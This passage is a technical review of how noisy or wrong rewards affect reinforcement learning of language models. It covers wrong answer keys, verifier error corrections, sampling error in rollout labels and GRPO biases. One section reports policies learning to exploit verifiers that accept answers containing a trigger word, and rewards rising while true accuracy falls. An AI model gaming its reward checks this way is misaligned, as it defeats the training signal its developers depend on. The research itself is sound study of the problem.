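Rahman and colleagues used the same kind of wrong key and reached a milder conclusion. They replaced the correct answer with the model's most frequent wrong one in up to 90 percent of 2,048 problems. With 30 percent of keys wrong, most of the seven combinations of model and subject had results close to those from training on correct keys. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70 percent of keys wrong, but Llama's results on those subjects and Qwen's on graph problems got worse starting at 50 percent. Llama's training reward on mathematics was almost the same at every noise level, so Llama seems to have fitted wrong keys as easily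 as correct ones.

### Corrections for known error rates

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model a checker's errors as random, with a false-positive rate u and a false-negative rate v. According to *Checking the Checkers*, their rule-based program rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. An AI verifier rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones.

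They propose two corrections. The backward correction needs both rates and recovers the exact reward on average:

corrected reward = (reward − u) ÷ (1 − u − v)

With u = 0.1 and v = 0.2, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. Correct answers then average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and wrong answers average 0.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) notes that the forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, v. This can work because the false-positive rate, u, affects only the size of the average update. If accepted answers get a weight of v and rejected answers v − 1, then with v = 0.2, correct answers average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Wrong answers average −(1 − u − v), which is negative whenever the checker is better than chance, so training moves probability away from them. Cai and colleagues estimate v during training by sending about 10 percent of the rule-based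 checker's rejections to a small AI verifier.

If every answer has the same error rates, the average update already points in the right direction. These corrections restore its size but enlarge the noise by the same factor. This helps when a fixed penalty keeps the policy near the original model, but otherwise it resembles a higher learning rate. Ordinary group normalisation would undo the correction, because it removes shifts and changes of scale, so the program must apply the correction after normalising.

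The measured gains from the forward correction vary with the type of error. When false negatives depended on an answer's format, it raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, it added 1.2 to 2.8 points. With wrong answer keys, Zhu and Kang found that it didn't help even with the true error rates. On a problem with a wrong key, every correct answer earns 0, so v = 1 and 1 − u − v equals −u. The reward on that problem favours wrong answers, and a correction based on average error rates doesn't distinguish the affected problems from the rest.

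### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the conflict comes from different standards. Rahman and colleagues ask whether a model still improves, while Zhu and Kang ask whether it matches one trained on clean data. A model can lose several points and still keep most of its gain, as Zhu and Kang's did, since even entirely wrong answer keys lowered its score by only 9.8 points on average.

Noise also does less harm when the errors are redrawn each time the policy visits a problem. In the runs of Plesner and colleagues, the policy visited each problem about 33 times. With a 30 percent flip rate, fewer than 1 percent of problems would have had flipped rewards on most of their visits, whereas fixed errors at the same rate would have given 30 percent of problems wrong rewards on every visit. *Checking the Checkers* attributes the conflict to the difference between random flips and wrong answer keys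 that match the model's own mistakes. That can't be the whole explanation, because Rahman and colleagues used such keys and found little loss at 30 percent noise.

A wrong key does more harm when the policy often gives the wrong answer that the key rewards. Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026) show this most directly in *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*, a study of speech recognition. They rewarded a model for matching automatic transcripts of bank calls. Switching from their best Whisper transcripts (14.6 percent word errors) to their worst (26.4 percent) raised the trained model's error rate only from 12.2 to 14.1 percent.

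Before training, a wrong word from the transcript appeared in only 10 to 30 percent of the model's samples. If all four samples in a group miss the word, they all lose the same amount of reward, and subtracting the group's average cancels the penalty. Kumar and colleagues trained the model to copy the worst transcripts before starting reinforcement learning. After this step, the wrong words appeared in more than 95 percent of samples, and the final error rate was 22.8 percent.

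The same mechanism may explain why the two studies of wrong keys differ. Zhu and Kang's model received a 149 percent higher average reward from the wrong keys than from the correct ones, so it was matching wrong keys very often. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, spread evenly over that range. On many of these problems, the model therefore already gave the correct answer often, which limits how often it could give any one wrong answer.

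Zhu and Kang also used random numbers as keys, with a result that is harder to explain. A policy should rarely match such keys, yet accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Group normalisation may be responsible. In a group of 16, it gives a single accidental match an advantage of nearly 4, and with no correct keys in the data, nothing pushes the policy back towards correct answers.

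A model's prior ability also affects how much noise it tolerates. Rahman and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. This model improved during reinforcement learning even with 70 percent of the answer keys wrong, while the standard instruction-trained version stayed flat or declined. The researchers emphasise the reasoning examples, but the mathematical text seems to have mattered more in the noisy setting. Training on the reasoning examples alone brought no meaningful improvement, while training on the text and then on solutions without reasoning brought modest gains.

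Longer training is a weaker explanation. If noise only slows learning, more steps should close the gap. Rad and colleagues stopped after 1,410 steps with accuracy still rising, so we can't tell from their runs whether the gap would have closed. Zhu and Kang stopped after three passes through the data because they saw no further improvement, which suggests more training wouldn't have helped their models.

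The choice of test set and starting model can also make training look more robust to reward noise than it is. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, so the Qwen model had probably seen the problems before. Training with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but most such gains disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer. A test on which random rewards help this much is a poor measure of the harm from noise. Of the 46 studies counted in *Checking the Checkers* that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

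Learning the expected answer format can also inflate the gains. In the experiment by Lv and colleagues, the model started at 4.8 percent accuracy, probably because it often failed to present its answer as the checker expected. It could have learned the format from very noisy rewards. Plesner and colleagues never corrupted their penalty for a missing code block, so that part of the reward stayed exact even at a 50 percent flip rate.

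The best-supported explanations are therefore the model's prior ability and how often it already gives the rewarded wrong answers. Contaminated tests may account for some of the mathematics results, but not for the Python ones. No experiment has trained the same model on the same problems at the same error rate, once with fixed errors and once with redrawn ones. Such a comparison would measure how much redrawing matters.

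### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The overall error rate is a poor guide if a policy can produce the feature that fools the verifier. Egashira and colleagues tested this on simple arithmetic tasks. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent for clean training. When it accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent. A feature that fooled the verifier only half the time did not cause this damage, because it gave the policy too small an advantage.

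Real checkers also make persistent errors on particular problems, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies these in an existing test suite. Such errors don't always become more common during training. *Checking the Checkers* describes a training experiment with incomplete Python tests. These tests accepted 15.3 percent of the untrained model's programs that stricter tests rejected. The errors inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points. The share of false positives didn't grow over 800 steps, so the policy apparently didn't learn a general way to exploit them.

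AI verifiers can do more damage than flipped rewards. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, well below the 0.817 they got with 40 percent of groups flipped. The small verifier's rewards kept rising while the true score fell, as is usual in over-optimisation. These were single runs, and the two verifiers differed in more than their error rates.

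### From flipped rewards to sampling error

None of these experiments estimated rewards from rollouts, but a single sampled verdict (K = 1) is closely related to a flipped reward. If a judge approves a good answer 80 percent of the time and a bad one 20 percent of the time, one verdict has the same distribution as a correct reward with a 20 percent chance of being flipped. The verdict's error is independent for each answer, so the relevant experiments are those that flipped rewards for individual answers.

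For a larger K, we can compare the two kinds of noise by dividing the reward's standard error by the difference in average reward between the two answers. When exact rewards are flipped at rate f, this ratio is √(f(1−f))/(1−2f). The table gives the flip rate that gives the same ratio as a soft label.

| Success probabilities of the two answers | K = 1 | K = 8 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
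| 0.6 and 0.4 | 40% | 25% | 7% |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 45% | 36% | 19% |

Sampling error from eight rollouts is therefore comparable to a flip rate of 5 percent when two answers' success probabilities are far apart and 36 percent when they are nearly equal. Uniform flips corrupt the labels of obviously good and obviously bad answers as often as those of borderline ones, whereas sampling error mostly affects answers with intermediate success probabilities. Sampling error should usually be less harmful than uniform flips at the equivalent rate, because confusing two nearly equal answers does little damage.

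Experiments with redrawn flips apply only when the program draws new rollouts or verdicts during policy training. A reward model's errors are fixed, so experiments with wrong answer keys are a closer comparison, although each wrong key affects only one problem. If the reward model overrates some recognisable kind of step, such as mistakes that the completer often repairs, the closest comparison is Egashira and colleagues' experiment with verifiers that a particular word could fool.

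## Do noisy labels favour some behaviours over others?

Sampling error favours no behaviour on average, because high and low errors cancel. It can favour some behaviours when a later step treats high and low errors differently, for example by counting any success or keeping only the top score. Arithmetic shows that these effects exist, but few experiments have measured them with sampled labels. The best-known results on noise and behaviour come from fixed wrong answers or completely random rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about sampling error.

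### Why the default answer is no

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple formula for how quickly a behaviour spreads under GRPO. With each batch, the logarithm of the behaviour's weight in the policy grows by

constant × share of answers with the behaviour × their average advantage

Suppose 30 percent of answers begin by restating the question, which does not affect their quality. Independent sampling error raises the rewards of some of these answers and lowers others. Their expected advantage is zero, so training should not make the habit more or less common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which a trait spreads if it correlates with reward, and finds that the equation tracks simulated GRPO training very well. Independent noise has no lasting correlation with any trait, so it should not favour one over another.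 This is an inference from the equation, since the paper does not study noisy labels.

A single run can still drift. Suppose a batch has 1,000 answers with p = 0.5, each with a soft label from eight rollouts. The average label of the 300 restating answers will typically differ from that of the other 700 by about 0.012, in either direction with equal probability. Over 100 batches, these differences typically add up to about 0.12, whereas a real advantage of 0.012 per batch would add up to 1.2.

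Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested the extreme case of random rewards, which carry no information. Every policy then gets the same average reward, so the true gradient is zero. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four algorithms. RLoo and REBEL, which follow the true gradient closely, left accuracy flat under random rewards but raised it under correct ones. PPO and GRPO, which add shortcuts such as clipping, changed accuracy considerably under random rewards. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. The behaviour that training favours under noisy labels therefore depends on the algorithm as well as on the noise.

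### Labels that reward an occasional success

A hard label is positive if any of K samples succeeds, so its average is 1−(1−p)^K instead of p, the chance that a single sample succeeds. This favours behaviour that succeeds occasionally on many problems over behaviour that succeeds reliably on fewer.

Suppose a model faces multiple-choice problems with four options. In one kind of step, the model applies a method that always works on half of the problems and never on the rest. In another, it stops reasoning, so each rollout picks an option at random.

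| Behaviour | Average soft label | Average hard label, K = 8 | Average hard label, K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the method | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Guess | 0.25 | 0.90 | over 0.99 |

Soft labels reward the method twice as much as guessing, while hard labels reward guessing nearly twice as much as the method. With more rollouts, hard labels favour guessing even more.

On any single problem, hard labels still rank the behaviours correctly. A policy that can distinguish the problems the method solves would learn to use it there. But the method's lead on those problems is only 0.10 with hard labels, compared with 0.75 with soft ones. A modest penalty for long answers could cancel the smaller lead.

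The preference for guesses comes from the hard-label rule rather than from sampling noise. With one rollout per label, the noise is greatest, but hard and soft labels are identical and the preference disappears. The arithmetic is certain, but the claim that hard labels would make a policy guess more is an inference. The policy usually learns from a PRM's scores rather than directly from the labels, and the PRM may score guesses low for other reasons.

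### Selection favours variable scores

Keeping only the highest score also creates a preference. Suppose an AI judge gives plain answers and elaborate answers the same average score of 0.60, and both deserve it. The judge's scores for plain answers have a standard deviation of 0.05 between calls. Elaborate answers are harder to judge, so their scores have a standard deviation of 0.20. The policy writes equal numbers of each, and a program keeps the candidate with the highest score. If the errors are normal and independent, elaborate answers win this often:

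| Candidates (n) | Elaborate answer wins |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 8 | 86% |
| 16 | 97% |
| 64 | over 99.9% |

With two candidates, selection favours neither style, because the elaborate answer's score is as likely to be below the plain one's as above it. With more candidates, the highest score usually comes from an elaborate answer, because those answers' scores are more widely spread and the low ones don't affect which answer wins. With eight candidates, the winner's score averages about 0.81, but its true quality is still 0.60. Training the policy to imitate the winners will then move the share of elaborate answers from 50 percent towards 86 percent in one round.

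Favouring variable behaviour would make sense if the variation in quality were real, because the best of eight uneven answers is better than the best of eight uniform answers with the same average quality. But noisy scores make uniform answers look uneven, and one score per answer isn't enough to distinguish real variation from noise.

Symmetric errors don't create this preference in a policy gradient, because it uses the low scores as well as the high ones. With lopsided errors, group normalisation can create the opposite preference. Suppose one behaviour always scores 0.5, while another scores 1.0 one time in six and 0.4 otherwise, so both average 0.5. In a group with one answer of each kind, dividing by the standard deviation gives the higher-scoring answer an advantage of 1 and the other −1, however large the gap between their scores. The variable behaviour scores higher only one time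 in six, so its average advantage is −0.67 and training discourages it.

The variance of a soft rollout label is p(1−p)/K, so two steps with the same success probability p and the same number of rollouts K have equally noisy labels. But a search program that gives some steps 64 rollouts and others eight would tend to overrate the less-tested steps. A reward model might also overrate unusual kinds of answer, because it has few examples of them from which to average out label errors, and selection would then favour those answers. Both predictions follow from the same arithmetic, but testing them directly would require comparing equally good behaviours whose labels differ only in noise.

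### A lucky ending and the reasoning before it

When a policy writes one full answer and gets one reward, that reward is a Monte Carlo label with K = 1 for all the reasoning that led to the answer. Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, measured how misleading that label can be. They took answers to mathematics problems by two 30-billion-parameter models, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3, kept the first 90 percent of the reasoning in each answer, and had the same model finish it again several times.

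For short, correct answers to hard problems, the share of new endings that were correct fell as low as 74 percent. Many incorrect answers contained reasoning from which the model could still reach the right result. The gap between the original outcome and the new ones was larger for shorter answers at all three difficulty levels, for both correct and incorrect answers.

Qian and colleagues conclude that short correct answers often depend on guesses. The success rate of new endings does not fully support this conclusion, because a sound but unfinished argument can also fail in the last tenth. The test does show that a single correct outcome overstates how reliably this model succeeds from the reasoning. If the probability of success after the cut is 0.74, a reward of 1 is too high by 0.26.

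This error alone doesn't make training favour short answers. The same reasoning gets a reward of 0 the other 26 percent of the time, so the average is right. The danger comes from a bonus for short correct answers, which many developers add to save computation. With a bonus of 0.5, a short route that succeeds 74 percent of the time gets an average reward of 1.11, more than the 0.95 for a long route that succeeds 95 percent of the time. More accurate rewards would not change those averages, but they do help if the bonus goes only to answers that the program has found to be reliable, as in the work of Qian and colleagues.

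Their basic algorithm, without a length bonus, has five steps:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each problem.
2. The program cuts each answer's reasoning at 90 percent and draws eight continuations. Each may be as long as the missing tenth plus a fixed allowance.
3. The share of continuations that succeed replaces the answer's original reward.
4. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages as usual.
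5. If an answer has a positive advantage but a wrong final result, the program replaces it with one of its correct continuations.

The program does not correct the opposite mismatch, where an answer reaches the right result from unpromising reasoning. Such an answer keeps its low reward, which discourages early guessing. The extra continuations roughly double the computation for generating answers.

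The table compares this with ordinary GRPO and with GRPO using 128 full answers per problem, which takes eight times as much compute per training step. LiveCodeBench (LCB) is a programming benchmark.

| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | LCB v5 | LCB v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, before training | 90.0 | 88.3 | 89.6 | 72.4 | 67.6 |
| Nemotron, GRPO | 91.7 | 89.2 | 91.5 | 72.5 | 70.9 |
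| Nemotron, GRPO with 128 answers | 90.8 | 89.0 | 91.9 | 70.7 | 70.6 |
| Nemotron, double rollout | 92.1 | 93.8 | 95.4 | 74.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3, before training | 92.5 | 83.8 | 87.1 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3, GRPO | 93.3 | 88.5 | 89.0 | 74.4 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3, GRPO with 128 answers | 90.4 | 87.1 | 87.5 | 72.2 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3, double rollout | 93.3 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 76.8 | 72.1 |

Double rollout had the highest total for each model on each subject, though not the highest score on every test. It also peaked in 16 to 30 training steps, compared with 30 to 45 for GRPO. Qian and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on these tests, which probably inflates all the trained results a little.

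It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from reducing noise. With Nemotron on mathematics, the average of the three AIME scores was 90.8 with ordinary GRPO, 92.9 with two continuations, 93.8 with eight and 93.2 with 16. Two continuations gave most of the gain, although they leave a lot of noise. The algorithm also swaps in correct endings and no longer bases the reward on the answer's own last tenth, and either change could help by itself. A run with a single fresh continuation and the swaps would separate these effects, but the figure reported for one continuation is the ordinary GRPO result.

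The position of the cut also matters. Cutting at 50 or 75 percent worked nearly as well as 90, but keeping a quarter of the reasoning or less made the model worse than before training. With none of the reasoning kept, the rewards for all 16 answers are estimates of the same success probability, so they differ only because of sampling error. Group normalisation then enlarges those differences to the same scale as real ones. This is unusually direct evidence that sampling error in the rewards can harm a policy, but it doesn't show that the error favours any particular behaviour.

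In separate runs, Qian and colleagues added a bonus for short answers, but only if the answer had a positive advantage after the extra sampling. Suppose the group's average reward is 0.85. An answer from the short route above would need at least seven successes in eight to qualify, which happens 34 percent of the time. If it were judged on a single outcome, it would qualify 74 percent of the time. Even with a very large bonus, Nemotron used more than 20,000 tokens per AIME problem at every checkpoint. GRPO with a standard length penalty went below 15,000 but lost accuracy. At the lengths that both methods reached, double rollout was more accurate. This fits the idea that a length bonus on single outcomes encourages unreliable short answers, though the two methods also used different length rules.

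### Did noise shorten the reasoning?

Corrupted rewards can coincide with shorter reasoning even without a bonus for brevity. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 1,343 tokens per AIME problem after training on correct answer keys and 932 after training on entirely wrong ones, about 30 percent less. With only 10 percent of the keys wrong, the answers were 76 tokens shorter. With half of the keys wrong, none of the five alternative algorithms consistently produced longer answers than GRPO.

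Wrong targets explain this much better than sampling error does. Because the wrong keys were fixed and came from the model's own answers, the policy could earn reward by repeating its usual mistakes, without learning to reason at greater length. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. The policy also became more likely to repeat its existing answers. Its entropy, which measures the variety of its outputs, was on average 9 percent lower than with correct keys. With several attempts per problem, its solve rate was up to 6.1 points below the untrained model's.

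Independent sampling error does not consistently favour one kind of answer, because it is as likely to lower the reward of a short wrong answer as to raise it. It could still affect length indirectly, by slowing the training that makes answers longer. The comparison of 1,343 and 932 tokens does not rule this out. Both figures come from trained models, so the wrong keys may have stopped the reasoning from growing instead of making it shrink.

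An experiment could test this by flipping the rewards of single answers at random, with the same model and error rate. If answers stayed long or only lengthened more slowly, wrong targets would be the cause. Until that test is run, the 30 percent figure is evidence about bad answer keys, and possibly about reward models with similar fixed errors, but not about labels estimated from too few rollouts.

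### Random rewards and existing habits

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains from rewards that carry no information. Each of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers received a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability, and the model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose. Changing the probability of a reward of 1 from 50 percent to 70, 30 or even 0.1 percent affected how fast accuracy improved, but not whether it improved. When the probability was zero, nothing changed because all the rewards were equal.

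Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65 percent of its MATH-500 answers, though it could not run the code. These answers were correct 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the rest. After training with random rewards, up to 95.6 percent of answers contained code. Simply making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points, and random rewards rarely helped the Llama and OLMo models. If noise does strengthen existing habits, its effect on accuracy depends on whether those habits help the model reach correct answers.

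Clipping could explain why random rewards favour some behaviours over others. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers. Clipping ignores further pushes on a token once its probability has moved too far in that direction, typically by 20 percent. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20 percent, because that would take it above 1, so clipping never blocks upward pushes on it. But its probability can fall by 20 percent, to 0.72, and clipping then blocks further downward pushes. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise or fall by 20 percent, so clipping can block pushes in both directions. Random rewards push up and down equally, so blocking only the downward pushes on common tokens should make those tokens more common.

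Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, and the robust improvement disappeared. However, runs without clipping were very unstable, and some of them improved by chance. The first version of their paper left the exact mechanism open, but the revised abstract of February 2026 presents clipping as the explanation. Oertell and colleagues found support for this explanation in a much simpler problem with two equally good choices. GRPO drifted towards whichever choice was more likely at the start, while a plain policy gradient did not.

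Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) present evidence against the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They repeated the Qwen experiment several times with and without clipping. Runs without clipping often improved, and some runs with clipping got worse. Clipping was active at most 0.2 percent of the time. They calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping, and concluded that clipping could not supply a useful signal.

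The repeated runs are better evidence than the size comparison, which doesn't rule out a gradual bias. Under random rewards, the ordinary part has no consistent direction, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of updates. A consistent push grows in proportion to the number of updates, so one that is a seventeenth as large would match that total after about 290 (17²) updates.

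Chen and colleagues found that the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell during training with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in either case. A less varied policy produces its most common behaviours more often, but those behaviours may be wrong. On a harder set of training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance fluctuated with little improvement, while two stronger models improved steadily early in training.

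They propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards do less damage to their correct answers. If c of the G answers in a group are correct, random rewards reduce the total advantage those answers should get by c(G−c)/G on average. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 when eight answers are correct and 3 when twelve are. But in both cases the loss equals the entire advantage, so correct answers have an expected advantage of zero whatever the model's strength. The formula may explain why strong models have steadier training curves, but it doesn't explain why their accuracy rises.

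Part of the gain may arise because Qwen2.5 had probably already seen the MATH-500 problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) compares random rewards, inverted rewards and rewards for the model's own most common wrong answers. On newly generated arithmetic problems, it finds that only accurate rewards steadily improved the model beyond its original ability. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorised answers that training makes easier to retrieve.

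Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores in several such studies, including this one. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what a few worked examples in the prompt can achieve without training. Shao and colleagues did find that even a prompt of meaningless placeholder text could raise the starting score. *Mirage or Method?* proposes more broadly that surprising results of this kind depend on whether the model can already solve the task when given several attempts.

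Chen and colleagues object that contamination can't fully explain the gains, because a smaller Qwen model that may also have seen the test problems did not gain as much, while a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model did. Without clipping, the Llama model's score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, but the model collapsed around step 150.

The safest conclusion is that GRPO can change a policy substantially even when its rewards contain no information. Whether the change consistently favours common habits is still in dispute, since those habits become less common in some runs, and clipping doesn't explain all the runs where they become more common. Extending these results to sampling error is an inference, because estimated rewards contain some information, and even a weak true signal pushes the policy in the same direction in every batch. Noise would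 matter most on questions where all the answers are about equally good, because the rewards there are nearly random.

### Easy and hard problems in small groups

GRPO compares each answer with its group's average, which is also estimated from a few samples. With groups of eight answers and a problem that the policy solves 10 percent of the time, 43 percent of groups contain no correct answer and produce no update. The remaining groups contain at least one correct answer, so their averages are at least 0.125, with a mean of about 0.18, above the true rate of 0.10. In these groups, GRPO therefore tends to underestimate how far a correct answer exceeds the policy's true average.

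Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, prove that in groups with both correct and wrong answers, the estimated advantages are on average too low for hard problems, those with a success rate below one half, and too high for easy ones. When the success rate is below 1/G, the estimates for hard problems are always too low, because every mixed group of G answers overstates that rate. They conclude that the policy learns too little from hard problems and too much from easy ones.

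That conclusion doesn't follow for the average update. The proof leaves out groups whose answers all get the same reward, which produce no update, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the bias disappears when those groups are included. The lack of updates from these groups balances the distortion in mixed groups, so the update averaged over all groups of eight is exactly seven eighths of the true gradient at every level of difficulty. An eighth is lost because each answer's own reward counts towards the average it is compared with. RLOO avoids this by averaging only the other answers' rewards.

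Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, does make the size of the average update depend on difficulty. The table shows the ratio of that update to the true gradient, assuming exact 0-or-1 rewards.

| Success rate on the problem | Groups of 8 | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 2.6 | 10 |

Small groups remove much of the extra weight that this division gives to very hard and very easy problems, shifting it towards problems of middling difficulty. The effect is the same at both extremes, so small groups don't favour easy problems over hard ones. If the program redrew each problem's group until it contained both successes and failures, problems with success rates of 0.1 and 0.9 would both get about 1.8 times the weight they get without redrawing.

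Yang and colleagues correct for the bias by keeping a running estimate of the policy's overall success rate. Their method uses this estimate to give more weight to correct answers on problems that look harder than average, and to wrong answers on problems that look easier. Across three models and three training algorithms, the average score on five mathematics tests rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points. For Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO, scores rose by 3.4 points on the hardest MATH-500 problems and hardly changed at the other levels. These results are good evidence that putting more weight on successes at hard problems can help, but they don't show that small groups had caused a bias against hard problems, because the same reweighting could also help a policy trained with exact averages.

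## Which methods reduce sampling error, and what do they cost?

The direct way to reduce sampling error is to draw more rollouts, but halving the error takes four times as many. Even eight extra endings per answer roughly double the compute used for generation in double-rollout training. Methods that need less compute reuse rollouts from a neighbouring step, concentrate rollouts where they are most useful, or train the reward model on success counts. Most of the measured gains are a few points of accuracy, and it is often unclear whether lower sampling error caused them. Methods that correct labels have larger reported gains, but they mainly address systematic error.

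### Borrowing from the next step

A completer's chance of success after step 2 equals its average chance after step 3, taken over all the third steps it might write. Rollouts from step 3 therefore carry information about step 2 as well. Sun and colleagues use this fact in compound Monte Carlo sampling, which replaces a step's soft label with

c × (this step's label) + (1−c) × (next step's label)

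For a fixed c, the mixture has the same expected value as the original label, provided that the same model writes the solution and the rollouts. The next step's label is the noisier of the two, because the next step may happen to be an unusually good or bad one. Let D be the variance of this step's label, p(1−p)/K, and let p′ be the success probability after the next step. As an estimate of p, the next label has variance

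D′ = (average of p′(1−p′))/K + variance of p′

The two labels come from separate rollouts and their errors are uncorrelated, so the mixture has variance c²D + (1−c)²D′. This is smaller than D whenever

D′/D < (1+c)/(1−c)

At c = 0.9, mixing helps if the next label's variance is less than 19 times this label's. The table shows the best mixture for p = 0.5 and K = 8.

| Standard deviation of p′ | Best c | Rollouts needed for the same variance without mixing |
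|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 10 |

In practice, the variance of p′ is unknown, so Sun and colleagues estimate it from the PRM's own predictions and search a short list of values for c. In their simulation, eight rollouts with this method gave about the same variance as ten without it. The method needs no extra rollouts and adds less than 1 percent to training time.

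Choosing c after seeing the labels introduces a small bias, which the proof for fixed c doesn't cover. When none of eight attempts succeeds, the estimated variance is zero, so no mixture appears to be an improvement and the label stays at 0. Other labels do get mixed, and if p = 0.1 and the program always picks c = 0.9 for them, the average label is 0.096 instead of 0.1.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on PRMs built from two base models, with K = 8 and 180,000 sampled solutions. Their experiment is one of the few that change the variance of the labels but not their source. The PRMs chose among 32 candidate answers to each MATH-500 problem. With a DeepSeek base model, the method raised accuracy from 23.6 to 25.8 percent. With a Qwen base model, accuracy stayed at 29.0 percent, and with 128 candidates it rose only from 31.6 to 31.8 percent.

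Lower variance probably doesn't explain most of the DeepSeek gain. In a separate run, Sun and colleagues fixed c at 0.99, which can reduce the variance by at most 2 percent. Accuracy still rose to 25.2 percent, so nearly three quarters of the gain appeared with almost no change in variance. The gain also depended on how wide a spread of values they trained the PRM to predict around each label, shrinking to 0.6 and 1.0 points with two other widths.

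### Finding the first error with fewer rollouts

Skipping steps that don't need checking also saves rollouts. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which looks for the first error in a wrong solution by binary search. The program cuts the solution in the middle and draws eight rollouts from that point. If any succeeds, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If all fail, it searches the first half. A solution with 16 pieces needs four cuts and 32 rollouts, compared with 128 rollouts to check every piece.

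Binary search leaves each label as noisy as before, but it checks fewer pieces and so has fewer chances to go wrong. Suppose that the first error is in piece 14 and that p is 0.3 after every earlier piece. Eight rollouts from such a point all fail 6 percent of the time. A search from the beginning has to pass 13 correct pieces, so it reports an error too early 54 percent of the time. Binary search checks only three of those pieces, so it reports an error too early 16 percent of the time. However, when it is wrong, the location it reports can be off by half the solution.

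The program also keeps its rollouts in a tree. It then searches failed rollouts that started from promising points, because these probably contain avoidable mistakes. With the same amount of computation, Luo and colleagues obtained 15 million labels this way and 200,000 by checking every step. Binary search reduces the work only about fourfold on a 16-piece solution, so most of the 75-fold difference probably comes from reusing rollouts.

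The gain in accuracy was much smaller. They trained PRMs on a tenth of the 15 million labels and used the scores to weight a vote among 64 answers by Gemini Pro. The weighted vote solved 69.4 percent of MATH-500 problems. An unweighted vote solved 67.2 percent, as did a vote weighted using labels from checking every step. The two sets of labels cover different partial solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

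In the same work, a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1 percent of steps correctly, compared with 63.3 percent for one trained on hard labels. Zhang and colleagues later found that hard labels worked as well or better, so which type is better seems to depend on the data and the test.

### More rollouts for uncertain steps

Eight rollouts are more than enough for a step from which the completer nearly always succeeds, but too few for a step with a success probability near 0.5. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) therefore varies the number of rollouts per step. It starts with six and adds more until the uncertainty falls below a threshold or the total reaches 32. Steps with an estimated success rate between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 rollouts on average, while those below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about seven.

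The program also sorts rollouts into three clusters by length and by the probability the model assigned to its own text. It estimates a success rate for each cluster and averages the three, weighted by the number of rollouts in each. This average equals total successes divided by total rollouts, so the final label is an ordinary soft label, although the clusters influence when sampling stops.

Stopping when the results look clear can bias the label. Under a simplified rule, the program draws six rollouts, stops if they all agree, and otherwise continues to 20. If the true success rate is 0.2, the first six all fail 26 percent of the time, and the program records 0 without drawing the rollouts that might have raised the estimate. An unusually high early count is nearly always followed by 14 more rollouts, which tend to lower the estimate. The average label is therefore 0.16 instead of 0.20.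 At a true success rate of 0.8, the bias is reversed and the average label is 0.84.

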